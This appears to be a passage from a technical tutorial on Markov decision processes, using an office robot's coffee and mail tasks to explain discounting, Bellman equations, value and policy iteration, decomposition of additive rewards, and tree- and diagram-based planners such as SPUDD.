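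The formula fits the messiest lab because the next mess there wipes out the gain from tidying, but in a tidier lab the gain lasts longer. If nobody tidies again, a lab that starts at tidiness 4 stays one degree ahead of a lab that starts at 3 until four messes have brought both down to 0. If the chance of a mess is 0.1 per step, raising the lab from 3 to 4 is worth 8.55 points, compared with 4.74 for raising it from 0 to 1. A robot with time for only one round of tidying therefore gains more in a nearly spotless lab than in a filthy one, which few designers would guess from the penalty.

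### Where the number could come from

One justification for discounting is economic. Boutilier and colleagues observe that a reward is worth more now than later if one can invest it in the meantime. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11% per step, whereas interest of 5% a year with one-minute steps would give a γ of about 0.9999999. The justification also doesn't apply to rewards the user can't invest, such as a cup of coffee.

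The user may prefer to have things sooner, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists time preference among the things that discounting expresses. But the office reward already subtracts 3 points for each step with an open request, so a five-step delay loses 15 points without any discounting. A designer who adds a discount for impatience should check that this penalty doesn't already cover it.

Another justification for discounting is that the process might stop. If the robot breaks down with probability 1 − γ after each step, it is still working at step t with probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward, without discounting, is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which equals the discounted return. Here, γ = 0.9 describes a robot that lasts ten steps on average. A robot that runs for 1,000 hours between breakdowns and acts once a minute would have a γ of about 0.99998.

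A constant γ also means that the robot is equally likely to break down in every state. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) objects that some systems cannot stop in certain states, and argues for modelling the end of the process directly, as a state that the agent never leaves. The model could then give the office robot a higher risk of breaking down when it is moving than when it is at rest.

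The third common reason for discounting is that it keeps the total reward of an endless job finite. With rewards between −M and M, the discounted total always lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ). This is a good reason to use a factor below 1, but not to prefer 0.9 to 0.999, since both keep the total finite. The lower factor is more convenient because it requires less computation. According to Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the computation needed by most algorithms for discounted problems grows with 1/(1 − γ), so 0.999 requires roughly a hundred times as much as 0.9.

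### The dispute over discounting

Boutilier and colleagues use discounting in most of their examples but doubt that it suits many of the tasks AI researchers care about. They find it hard to justify valuing future rewards less than immediate ones, except in economics and in processes that may stop at any moment. In the office domain, for example, a user who wants coffee at nine and again at three probably cares as much about the second cup as the first.

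The roboticists Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. They call discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and show how it can stop a planner from reaching its goal. Their robot starts at position 0 in a row of six and has to reach position 5. A step from position x has a cost of x + 1, so the walk has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost of pushing is infinite, so the best plan is to walk. At γ = 0.9, the total cost is 10 for pushing and 11.4 for walking, so the best plan is to keep pushing and never reach the goal.

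Discounting shrinks delayed harms as much as delayed rewards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) considers a plan that brings an immediate benefit B but makes a penalty C unavoidable d steps later. A discounting agent prefers this plan to doing nothing whenever B > γᵈC. At γ = 0.9, gaining 1 point now outweighs losing 100 points 44 steps later. The loss gains weight as it approaches, but by then it may be too late to avoid.

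The effect also appears in training. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies language models on multi-turn tasks, describes discounting as a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, each extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%, so ten extra turns reduce it by about 40%. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks, where a long solution is often the right one.

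*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) raises a different objection, which concerns endless tasks with too many states for a table. A table can hold a policy that is best in every state, but a neural network may be able to represent only policies that are each better in some states and worse in others. Discounted values alone don't rank such policies. Comparing them from the robot's starting state would rank them, but a robot with an endless job may never return to that state. The paper recommends ranking policies by average reward per step, which under mild conditions is a single number for each policy.

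One reply is to keep discounting but move γ closer to 1. Any MDP with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ above which every plan that is best under discounting also has the best average reward. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) derives an upper bound on this threshold from the rewards and transition probabilities. Naik and colleagues had already objected that the threshold depends on how the environment behaves, which a learning agent doesn't know, and that many learning algorithms become unstable as γ nears 1. The first objection matters less for the office planner, which has the model.

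Part of the second problem comes from the size of the values, which *Reward Centering* (2024) reduces by subtracting the average reward from every reward. In its example, an agent goes round a loop of three states and receives 3 points on one transition and nothing on the others, for an average of 1 per step. The state just before the reward has a value of 11.1 at γ = 0.9 and 101 at γ = 0.99. Centering reduces these values to 1.07 and 1.01.

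The two sides also disagree about what the discount factor is for. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that γ is sometimes a real preference and sometimes only a setting that makes an algorithm work. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) calls the discounted objective a "crutch", because researchers usually train agents on discounted sums and then judge them by total or average reward. If γ is only a setting, 0.9 can misstate what the user wants and still be acceptable, as long as the resulting plan does well on the measure the user cares about. In the example of the robot at the wall, the plan does poorly on that measure.

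Meinert and colleagues point out that a single finite harm has no effect on a long-run average reward, so a robot that wrecks the lab once and then works perfectly forever scores as well as one that never wrecked it. They conclude that no way of adding up rewards over time is neutral. The objection to 0.9 in the office seems right, since neither interest rates nor breakdowns lead to that number, but that doesn't mean the user wants average reward.

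Meinert and colleagues recommend an explicit constraint over a larger penalty for outcomes that the agent should avoid whenever they might occur. At γ = 0.9, deterring a robot from taking 1 point now requires a penalty of about 37,600 points if the harm comes 100 steps later, and about 1.4 billion points if it comes 200 steps later.

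## Computing values: coffee first or mail first

The discounted total of the mail run covers only one fixed sequence of events, but a planner has to choose an action in every state, allowing for failures and later choices. Bellman's 1957 work provides an equation for this, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

### The Bellman equations

Suppose the robot follows a policy π, which gives the action π(s) in state s. Its return is the reward it gets now plus γ times its return from the next step onward. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

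V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. If actions have costs, the cost of π(s) comes off the right-hand side. The full office has 400 states, so there are 400 of these equations with 400 unknown values. They are linear, and standard methods for simultaneous equations solve them exactly.

For the best policy, the robot takes whichever action leads to the highest expected value:

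V*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′).

The maximum makes these equations non-linear, so the planner can't solve them in one go. The quantity it compares for each action is the action value,

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The policy that picks the action with the highest score under a given set of values is usually called the *greedy policy*, as in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003). Rawat proves that no policy can beat the greedy policy for V*, even one that acts at random or remembers the whole past. The average score over actions can't exceed the highest score, and this holds at every step.

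### Two jobs and a deadline

Boutilier and colleagues work through a small version of the office problem that leaves out the lab and all movement. The user wants coffee and has mail waiting. The robot earns 3 points on each step with no open coffee request and 1 point on each step with no undelivered mail. It can get coffee, deliver coffee, pick up mail or deliver mail. Delivering coffee succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing, so the robot can try again. The other three actions always work. No new requests or letters arrive.

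They first give the robot a fixed number of steps and don't discount. With no steps left, the value of a state is just its reward. With t steps left, it is

Vₜ(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′),

so the planner can work backwards from the end.

| Jobs left | In hand | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee and mail | Mail | 0 | 1 | 2 |
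| Coffee and mail | Coffee | 0 | 0.9 | 2.43 |
| Coffee and mail | Both | 0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Coffee | Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 1 | 2.9 | 5.43 |
| Mail | Nothing | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mail | Mail | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| None | – | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a robot is holding both the coffee and the mail and has one step left. Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 3 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Delivering the mail earns a certain reward of 1, so the robot delivers the mail.

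With two steps left and nothing in hand, the robot can fetch one item and try once to deliver it. Fetching mail leads to a state worth 1 and fetching coffee to a state worth 0.9, so it fetches the mail. With three steps left, fetching coffee leaves time for two delivery attempts and leads to a state worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.43, while fetching mail leads to a state worth 2. The robot therefore fetches the coffee, and Boutilier and colleagues note that it also does so with more than three steps left.

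### The endless version at γ = 0.9

We now remove the deadline and discount rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The problem is small enough to solve by hand, starting from the state in which both jobs are done.

Once both jobs are done, the robot earns 4 points per step for ever, so V = 4 + 0.9V, which gives V = 40. Every action has this same score, because no action can bring back the coffee request or the letter. The robot may therefore wait or keep fetching unrequested coffee. A small penalty for every action except waiting would break the tie in favour of waiting.

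When only the mail is left and the robot already has it, the robot earns 3 now and finishes on the next step, so the value is 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39. If it still has to pick the mail up, the value is 3 + 0.9 × 39 = 38.1.

**Only coffee left.** With the coffee in hand, the robot earns 1 for the delivered mail and then tries to deliver the cup. A failed attempt leaves it where it was, so the unknown value appears on both sides:

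V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 40 + 0.7V) = 11.8 + 0.63V.

So 0.37V = 11.8 and V = 31.89. Without the coffee in hand, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 31.89 = 29.70.

When both items are in hand and neither has been delivered, delivering the mail first has a value of 0.9 × 31.89 = 28.70. Trying to deliver the coffee once and then taking the best actions has a value of 0.9 × (0.3 × 39 + 0.7 × 28.70) = 28.61, so delivering the mail first is slightly better.

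**Both left, nothing in hand.** This needs two more values. If the robot has only the coffee, it does best to deliver it before going for the mail:

V = 0.9 × (0.3 × 38.1 + 0.7V), so V = 10.287/0.37 = 27.80.

If the robot has only the mail, delivering it leads to the state where only the coffee is left to deliver and the robot is holding nothing, for a value of 0.9 × 29.70 = 26.73. When the robot starts with nothing in hand, getting coffee has a value of 0.9 × 27.80 = 25.02 and picking up mail has a value of 0.9 × 26.73 = 24.06, so the robot gets the coffee first.

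| Jobs left | In hand | Value at γ = 0.9 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail | Nothing | 25.02 | Get coffee |
| Coffee and mail | Mail | 26.73 | Deliver mail |
| Coffee and mail | Coffee | 27.80 | Deliver coffee |
| Coffee and mail | Both | 28.70 | Deliver mail |
| Coffee | Nothing | 29.70 | Get coffee |
| Coffee | Coffee | 31.89 | Deliver coffee |
| Mail | Nothing | 38.10 | Pick up mail |
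| Mail | Mail | 39 | Deliver mail |
| None | – | 40 | Any |

So the best order depends on what is already in hand. A rough way to predict it is to divide the points per step that a job will add by the average number of actions it still needs. Coffee takes 1/0.3 = 3.33 delivery attempts on average, so it scores 3/3.33 = 0.9 when the cup is in hand and 3/4.33 = 0.69 when it isn't. Mail scores 1 in hand and 0.5 at the mailbox. The job with the higher score is the best one to do first in all four states with both jobs left. This shortcut ignores discounting, and with nothing in hand the best choice reverses if γ falls below 1/6.

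### Value iteration

Working back from the finished state was easy because the jobs can only be completed, never undone. In the full office, letters keep arriving and the lab keeps getting messier, so there is no last state to start from. Value iteration handles this by starting from a guess and improving it:

1. Give every state a starting value, such as its reward.
2. For each state, use the current values to work out the score Q(s, a) of every action, and take the highest score as the state's new value.
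3. Repeat step 2 until the values barely change.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest score.

If value iteration starts with the reward as its guess, k rounds give the best discounted return with k steps to go. Running it on an endless job therefore means solving a series of finite jobs, each one step longer than the last.

The method converges because each round shrinks the errors by at least the factor γ. Take two sets of values, V and W, that differ by at most d in any state. For any one action, the expected next values also differ by at most d, since each is a weighted average with the same weights. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γd, and adding the same reward to both doesn't change it. If no action's score differs by more than γd, the highest scores can't either. Writing T for one round of updates, this means

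max |TV − TW| ≤ γ max |V − W|,

where each maximum is over all states. Mathematicians call an update with this property a *contraction*.

Now let W be V*. A round of updates leaves V* unchanged because it satisfies the Bellman equation. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, and after k rounds the error is at most γᵏ times the original. The Bellman equation also has only one solution. If there were two, a round of updates would bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

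In the example, the largest error at the start is 36, in the state where both jobs are done, which has a reward of 4 and a value of 40. It takes 78 rounds to bring every estimate within 0.01 of its true value. The plan settles much sooner, because the planner only needs to rank the actions correctly to choose well. On the second round, the best action with nothing in hand is to pick up mail, as in the two-step problem. From the third round on, it is to get coffee, although the estimated value on the third round is 1.84 and the true value is 25.02.

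A planner can bound the error in its values by how much they changed in the last round, even though V* is unknown. If the largest change was ε, the new values are within γε/(1 − γ) of V*. At γ = 0.9 that is 9ε, so the planner can stop with values accurate to 0.01 once the largest change is about 0.001. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99ε, so the largest change must fall to about 0.0001 for the same accuracy.

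### Policy iteration

Howard's method, from 1960, works on the policy directly:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Evaluate it exactly, by solving the linear equations for V^π.
3. In each state, check whether some other action scores higher than the policy's own action when the robot follows the old policy afterwards. If so, switch to the best such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no action changes.

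Suppose the robot starts with a policy that deals with the mail before touching the coffee, whatever it is holding. Only two states change on the way to the best policy:

| Round | Coffee in hand, mail at the mailbox | Nothing in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up mail (25.83) | Pick up mail (24.06) |
| 2 | Deliver coffee (27.80) | Pick up mail (24.06) |
| 3 | Deliver coffee (27.80) | Get coffee (25.02) |

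In round 1, getting coffee when the robot holds nothing scores only 0.9 × 25.83 = 23.25, because the old policy would then put the cup aside and deal with the mail. The planner therefore keeps the mail-first action in that state, but it changes the policy so that a robot already holding coffee delivers it. With that change, getting coffee scores 25.02, so the planner switches to getting coffee first. The third evaluation leads to no further changes, so the policy is optimal.

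Switching actions never makes the policy worse. In every state, taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Taking new actions on the first two steps is at least as good as doing so only on the first, and the same holds for each further step, so always taking the new actions is at least as good as the old policy. Each round that changes the value produces a strictly better policy, and there are finitely many policies, so the process must stop. At that point, no action scores higher than the one the policy chooses, so the policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation for the best policy.

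In practice, policy iteration takes far fewer rounds than its upper limit, the number of possible policies. According to Rawat, value iteration needs 44 rounds to cut the error a hundredfold at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, while policy iteration typically finishes in 5 to 10 at either value. In Rawat's test on a model of economic growth with 1,000 states and γ = 0.96, value iteration took 567 rounds and policy iteration took 11. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds because, as Rawat shows, it is Newton's method for solving equations, applied to the Bellman equation. Each round fixes the actions that currently look best, which makes the problem linear, and then solves it exactly.

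Each round of policy iteration takes more computation, though. For the 400-state office with eight actions, a round of value iteration takes on the order of 400² × 8, or 1.3 million, multiplications. Solving the linear equations for policy iteration adds roughly 400³, or 64 million. *Modified policy iteration* avoids most of that extra computation by evaluating each policy only approximately, with a few rounds of updates in which the actions stay fixed. Boutilier and colleagues report that it can work extremely well in practice. All of these methods visit every state, unless the planner groups states with equal values in a tree.

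### Additive rewards without additive values

The reward in the example is the sum of one part for coffee and one for mail. Solving the two jobs separately and adding the results would be convenient.

For a fixed policy, this works exactly. The return is a sum of coffee points and mail points, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. So

V^π(s) = V^π_coffee(s) + V^π_mail(s),

where both parts come from the same policy. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this for action values and for any weighted sum of reward components.

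For the best policy, it generally fails. Take a robot with nothing in hand that cares only about coffee. Once the coffee has arrived, the value is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With the cup in hand it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 30/0.37 = 21.89, and with nothing in hand it is 0.9 × 21.89 = 19.70. A robot that cares only about mail needs two certain steps to reach a value of 10, so it starts with 0.81 × 10 = 8.10. The sum is 27.80, but the best the real robot can do is 25.02. (The value with coffee in hand was also 27.80, which is a coincidence.)

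Splitting the value of each plan into its two parts shows where the difference comes from.

| From nothing in hand | Coffee part | Mail part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee first | 19.70 | 5.32 | 25.02 |
| Mail first | 15.96 | 8.10 | 24.06 |
| Each job solved alone | 19.70 | 8.10 | 27.80 |

Each row adds up, but the last row combines the coffee part of one plan with the mail part of the other, and one robot can't follow both. Going for the coffee first delays the mail and loses 2.78 points, while going for the mail first delays the coffee by two steps and loses 3.74. A second robot that took over the mail would make the last row achievable, so it would be worth 2.78 points in this office.

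Once only one job is left, nothing competes with it, so the sum of the separate values is exact. For instance, with the mail delivered and the coffee in hand, the separate values are 21.89 and 10, which add up to the 31.89 found earlier.

*Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) attributes the failure to the maximum in the Bellman equation. The maximum of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the maxima, because the same action must be used for every term in the sum.

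Guestrin and colleagues use an example in which the competition is much stronger. An administrator looks after a ring of computers and earns money on each step for every machine that works, but can reboot only one machine at a time. A working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if the machine before it in the ring works and 0.475 if that machine has failed. The reward is a sum with one term per machine, and the value of a fixed policy can be split the same way. But each machine's part of the value also depends on the state of other machines, which its reward ignores. The same happens in the office, where the mail part of the value under the coffee-first plan is 5.32 with the coffee request open and would be 8.10 without it.

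### The sum as an upper bound

The separate values always err in the same direction. Let the reward be R₁ + … + Rₙ, let π* be the best policy for the whole, and let Vᵢ* be the best achievable value for part i alone. Then

V*(s) = V₁^π*(s) + … + Vₙ^π*(s) ≤ V₁*(s) + … + Vₙ*(s).

The equality is the addition rule for a fixed policy. The inequality holds because π* is one of the policies available for each part, so it can't do better on that part than the part's best policy. The two sides are equal in a state exactly when π* is also best for every part starting from that state.

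*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains the same upper bound for the action values of weighted sums if the weights are positive. The condition matters because a negative weight turns a goal into something to avoid, and the best policy for reaching a goal is little help in estimating how well the robot can avoid it.

If the upper bound on one action's value is below what another action is sure to achieve, the planner can drop the first action without working out its exact value. Boutilier and colleagues describe a 1997 method of this family by Boutilier, Brafman and Geib. It splits a problem by its reward components and uses the sum of the separate values to guide a search. When the parts don't interact, the sum is exact and the search never has to backtrack.

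### Acting on the separate values

A simpler method is to skip the search and always take the action with the highest sum of separate scores. In the example, this method correctly chooses coffee when starting with nothing in hand, because getting coffee scores 0.9 × (21.89 + 8.10) = 26.99 and picking up mail scores 0.9 × (19.70 + 9) = 25.83.

The robot chooses badly when it starts with the mail in hand and no coffee. Delivering the mail scores 0.9 × (19.70 + 10) = 26.73, and getting coffee scores 0.9 × (21.89 + 9) = 27.80, so it gets the coffee first. With both items in hand, trying to deliver the coffee scores 29.99 and delivering the mail scores 28.70, so the robot keeps trying to deliver the coffee until it succeeds, then delivers the mail. Its expected return is 25.61, compared with 26.73 if it had delivered the mail at the start.

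The separate mail value causes this mistake. It is 9 for a letter in hand, which assumes that the robot will deliver the letter on this step. The same assumption applies on the next step, and the robot puts off the delivery each time. Under the policy the robot actually follows, a letter in hand is worth only 6.57 while the robot is also holding undelivered coffee.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this choice for agents that learn. Each subagent has its own reward and reports a score for every action, and an arbitrator takes the action with the highest total. If each subagent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of the subagent's own best policy, the whole system's policy is suboptimal. If each uses Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy the system actually follows, the result is globally optimal. In the office, a mail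 subagent trained with Sarsa would learn the value of 6.57. The scores would then lead a robot holding both coffee and mail to deliver the mail, which is the right choice.

### Merging solved problems exactly

In *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, Singh and Cohn (1998) start from separate solutions to each task and still guarantee the best combined policy. They treat each task as an MDP with its own states and actions. The rewards from the tasks are added together, and a constraint limits which actions can be taken at the same time. In the office, the constraint would be that the robot can act on only one task at each step. Without such a constraint, the robot could take the best action for each task at once.

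Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each combined state. The upper bound starts as the sum of the separate values and the lower bound as the largest of them. When the robot is holding nothing, these are 27.80 and 19.70, and the true value is 25.02. The algorithm then applies the Bellman update to both bounds and discards any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. It updates only states that the robot can reach from its starting state with the remaining actions.

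In the office example, the algorithm first bounds the score for getting coffee between 19.70 and 26.99, and the score for picking up mail between 17.73 and 25.83. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm has to narrow them before it can discard either action. If the robot must act before the algorithm has finished, it takes the action with the highest lower bound, which is getting coffee.

The lower bound requires that rewards are never negative, because the robot can then pursue its most valuable task and lose nothing on the others. If the same example uses penalties instead, −3 for an open request and −1 for undelivered mail, the true value with nothing in hand becomes −14.98. The separate values become −10.30 for coffee and −1.90 for mail. Their sum, −12.20, is still an upper bound, but the larger of the two, −1.90, is no longer a lower bound. A designer who uses penalties, as the full office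 reward does, would have to shift the rewards up so that none is negative before using this method.

Singh and Cohn tested it on a simulated animal that had to find food and avoid a predator on a small grid. Each task alone had 625 states, and together they had 15,625. Ordinary value iteration on the combined problem needed about a million single-state updates. Starting from the two separate solutions, the new algorithm reached the optimum 4 to 5 times faster. Choosing actions greedily by the sum of the separate values took no further computation but performed well below the optimum. The new algorithm's saving is limited because it still works on combined states, whose number multiplies with each added task.

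### Thousands of tasks

Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues (1998), in *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, gave up the guarantee to handle far larger problems. Their example was a simulated air campaign with many targets, each of which yields a reward if a weapon hits it within a certain time window. The targets don't affect one another except that they all draw on the same limited supply of weapons and aircraft.

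The method has two phases. Before the campaign, the planner solves each target on its own, for every time step and every number of weapons it might receive. During the campaign, it repeats three steps:

1. It hands out the remaining weapons one at a time, each to the target where one more weapon adds the most value.
2. It looks up how many of its assigned weapons each target should get now, and how many the planner should hold back in case the first ones miss.
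3. It carries out those actions, observes the results and shares out the remaining weapons again.

When the total supply is the only limit, handing out weapons one by one in step 1 gives the highest possible sum of separate values, because each extra weapon adds less than the one before. If a target is worth 90 points and each weapon hits with probability 0.25, the first weapon adds 22.5 points before its cost. A second one sent at the same time adds 16.9, because it matters only if the first misses.

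This sum is a lower bound on the true value, whereas Singh and Cohn's is an upper bound because it assumes each task has the robot to itself. Meuleau and colleagues divide the weapons among the targets first, so the campaign could achieve their sum by keeping to that division. Moving weapons between targets as results come in can usually do better, but the method doesn't plan for those moves, so its policy may not be optimal. Limits on how many aircraft can fly at once make the estimate less reliable, because the separate solutions may together need more aircraft than are available.

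An exact solution took about 10 minutes for 5 targets and 50 weapons, and up to 6 hours for 6 targets and 60 weapons. The approximate method handled 1,000 targets, 10,000 weapons and 100 aircraft in about 35 minutes. On problems small enough to solve exactly, it came close to the optimum, but so did much cruder rules, so those tests are weak evidence of the method's quality. With 100 targets or more it clearly beat the crude rules, though nobody could compute the optimum for comparison.

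Adding up separate values has since become common in systems with many agents. In *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, Chen and Peng (2025) say the theoretical reasons for its success are still underexplored.

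## Value trees and other compact ways to plan

Value iteration and policy iteration compute a separate value for every state, although many states share a value. In the coffee-and-mail problem, the mail can be at the mailbox, in the robot's hands or delivered, the coffee request can be open or met, and the robot may or may not be holding a cup. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, but the table of values needed only nine rows, because a cup in hand makes no difference once the user has had coffee.

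A *value tree* records such groups. It tests features, as a reward tree does, and holds a value at each leaf. A planner that works on leaves does one calculation per group instead of one per state. It has to find the groups without first listing the states, because in a large problem the list would be too long.

### Working backwards from the reward

Classical planners already handle sets of states in this way. In *goal regression*, the planner starts from the goal and works out what must be true before each action for the goal to hold afterwards. Boutilier and colleagues apply it to an office problem without locations or chance, where the goal is to have no open coffee request and no undelivered mail. If the last action is delivering the mail, the robot must be holding it beforehand, with the mailbox empty and the coffee delivered. If the action before that is delivering the coffee, the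 robot must be holding both items. Going back through two more actions, picking up the mail and getting coffee, leaves only the condition that mail is waiting. The four-step plan therefore works from every state with mail waiting, and the planner never has to list those states.

An MDP has no single goal to start from, and an action can lead to several different states. *Decision-theoretic regression* deals with both problems by starting from the reward tree and keeping track of probabilities. It needs a model that stores transition probabilities by feature. For each action and each feature, the model gives the chance of each next value as a small table or tree over the few present features that affect it. This format is known as a dynamic Bayesian network. One round of regression then works like this:

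1. Take the current value tree, which at the start is the reward tree.
2. For one action, look up the tree of probabilities for the feature that the value tree tests first.
3. At each leaf of that tree, graft on the probability tree for the next feature that the value tree tests. Skip this if the next feature can't matter there, and leave out any test already made higher up.
4. At each leaf of the combined tree, compute the expected value of the next state, multiply it by γ and add the present reward.
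5. Do the same for every other action, and keep the highest score in each region.

Suppose the reward is −3 while a coffee request is open and 0 otherwise, no new requests arrive, and 95% of deliveries in the office succeed. The reward tree has one test and two leaves. Whether the request is still open after the robot tries to deliver coffee depends on whether the request is open now and whether the robot is in the office and has coffee. With no open request, the score for delivering is 0. With an open request and the robot in the office holding coffee, it is −3 + 0.9 × 0.05 × (−3) = −3.135. In all other cases it is −3 + 0.9 × (−3) = −5.7. A tree with three tests and four leaves covers all 400 states, because the mail and the lab don't affect this score.

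### An example with three features

Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the grafting with three yes-or-no features, X, Y and Z. In the current value tree, a state is worth 8.1 if Y is true. If Y is false, it is worth 9 if Z is true and 0 if Z is false. The action has two independent effects:

- If X is true now, Y will be true next with probability 0.9. If X is false, Y stays as it is.
- If Y is true now, Z will be true next with probability 0.9. If Y is false, Z stays as it is.

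The value tree tests Y first, so the planner starts with the probability tree for Y. This has three leaves: X true, X false with Y true, and X false with Y false. At the first leaf, Y might be false at the next step, so Z matters, and the planner adds the whole probability tree for Z. At the second, Y is certain to be true at the next step and the value will be 8.1 regardless of Z, so the planner adds nothing. At the third, the planner adds the tree for Z without its test of Y, since Y is already known to be false.

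| X now | Y now | Z now | Chance of Y next | Chance of Z next | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Either | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.10 |
| True | False | True | 0.9 | 1 | 8.19 |
| True | False | False | 0.9 | 0 | 7.29 |
| False | True | Either | 1 | Not needed | 8.10 |
| False | False | True | 0 | 1 | 9.00 |
| False | False | False | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, Y is true next with probability 0.9, which contributes 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Otherwise the state is worth 9 if Z is true, which contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 0.81. The total is 8.10.

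Six leaves for eight states is a small saving. But if the problem had ten more yes-or-no features that affected neither Y nor Z, it would have 8,192 states and the tree would still have six leaves.

Adding a second action that leaves everything unchanged shows what the maximum does. The present reward and the discount are the same for both actions, so the planner can compare the expected next values directly. When Y is true, both actions give 8.1. When Y is false and Z is true, the second action gives 9 and the first gives at most 9. When Y and Z are both false, the first action gives 7.29 if X is true, and both actions give 0 if X is false. The combined tree has only four leaves, since X now matters only when Y and Z are both false.

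### Structured policy iteration

Craig Boutilier, Richard Dearden and Moises Goldszmidt built these steps into a planner called *structured policy iteration*, which they introduced in 1995 and described in more detail in 2000. It is modified policy iteration with trees in place of tables, and the policy is also a tree, with an action at each leaf. In their office example, if a request is open and the robot has coffee, it delivers the coffee when it is in the office and otherwise moves towards the office, unless it is in the mailroom and mail is waiting, in which case it picks up the mail.

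To evaluate a policy, the planner takes each leaf of the policy tree, does the regression only for that leaf's action, and attaches the result to the leaf. After a few rounds, it computes the trees for all the actions and changes the policy wherever another action scores higher. It repeats both stages until the policy stops changing.

The main test was a manufacturing problem in which an agent has to shape, paint and join two objects, with a reward that depends on the quality of the result. One version had 1.7 million states, but its value tree had only about 40,000 leaves, and the planner took much less than half as long as ordinary modified policy iteration. On small problems with little regularity, building the trees took more time than it saved, though the trees generally still needed less memory.

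### Diagrams that share subtrees

A tree often has to contain the same tests in more than one branch. The office reward tree, for example, has the same tests for coffee and tidiness twice, once for mail in the mailbox and once for mail in the robot's hands. An *algebraic decision diagram* keeps one copy and lets both branches lead to it. Every path must test the features in the same order. Merging identical parts and removing any test whose outcomes all lead to the same place then shrinks the diagram. The office reward tree has 11 tests and 30 leaves, while the diagram has 8 tests and 10 leaves, one for each reward from −9 to 0.

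The SPUDD planner runs value iteration on such diagrams. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) compared the planner with structured policy iteration on versions of the manufacturing problem, using a discount factor of 0.9. The state counts below are for the original problems.

| States | Leaves in tree | Time with trees | Leaves in diagram | Tests in diagram | Time with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
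| 55,296 | 7,879 | 37 minutes | 147 | 828 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1.8 million | 37,315 | 4.1 hours | 178 | 2,169 | 7.7 minutes |
| 10.6 million | 168,207 | 27 hours | 208 | 4,711 | 1 hour |
| 63.7 million | Too large to run | – | 238 | 7,431 | 4.1 hours |

The second row is the 1.7-million-state problem again. Only 178 different values occur among all its states, and the tree needed tens of thousands of leaves because it repeated them. The times come from a 300 MHz workstation with one gigabyte of memory. The sizes are better evidence than the times, which Hoey and colleagues warn are hard to compare because the two programs were written differently.

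The survey's figure of 268 million states for the last problem is its size after recoding. SPUDD accepts only yes-or-no features, so it has to represent a feature with more values by several of them. In the office, the robot's location and the lab's tidiness have five values each, so each would need three yes-or-no features. Recoding would raise the number of states from 400 to 1,024, and 624 of them could never occur.

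The 1.8-million-state problem is a smaller problem with one added feature, which affects nothing and which no action changes. Adding the feature left the value diagram the same size, but SPUDD's running time rose from 279 to 462 seconds because SPUDD computes transition probabilities for all features in advance, including irrelevant ones. The running time with trees hardly changed.

Because diagrams use a fixed order of tests, even the smallest diagram for some functions is exponentially larger than a well-chosen tree. For other functions, the smallest diagram is exponentially smaller. A diagram's size depends heavily on the order, and finding the best order is computationally hard.

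### When the structure disappears

A tree or diagram needs at least one leaf for every distinct value, so it helps only if there are few distinct values. A sum can easily produce many. Suppose four yes-or-no features add 1, 2, 4 and 8 points to the reward when true. Each of the 16 combinations of features then gives a different total, from 0 to 15. The sum can be written with four weights, but a tree or diagram needs 16 leaves. With 20 features and weights that keep doubling, it would need 1,048,576 leaves.

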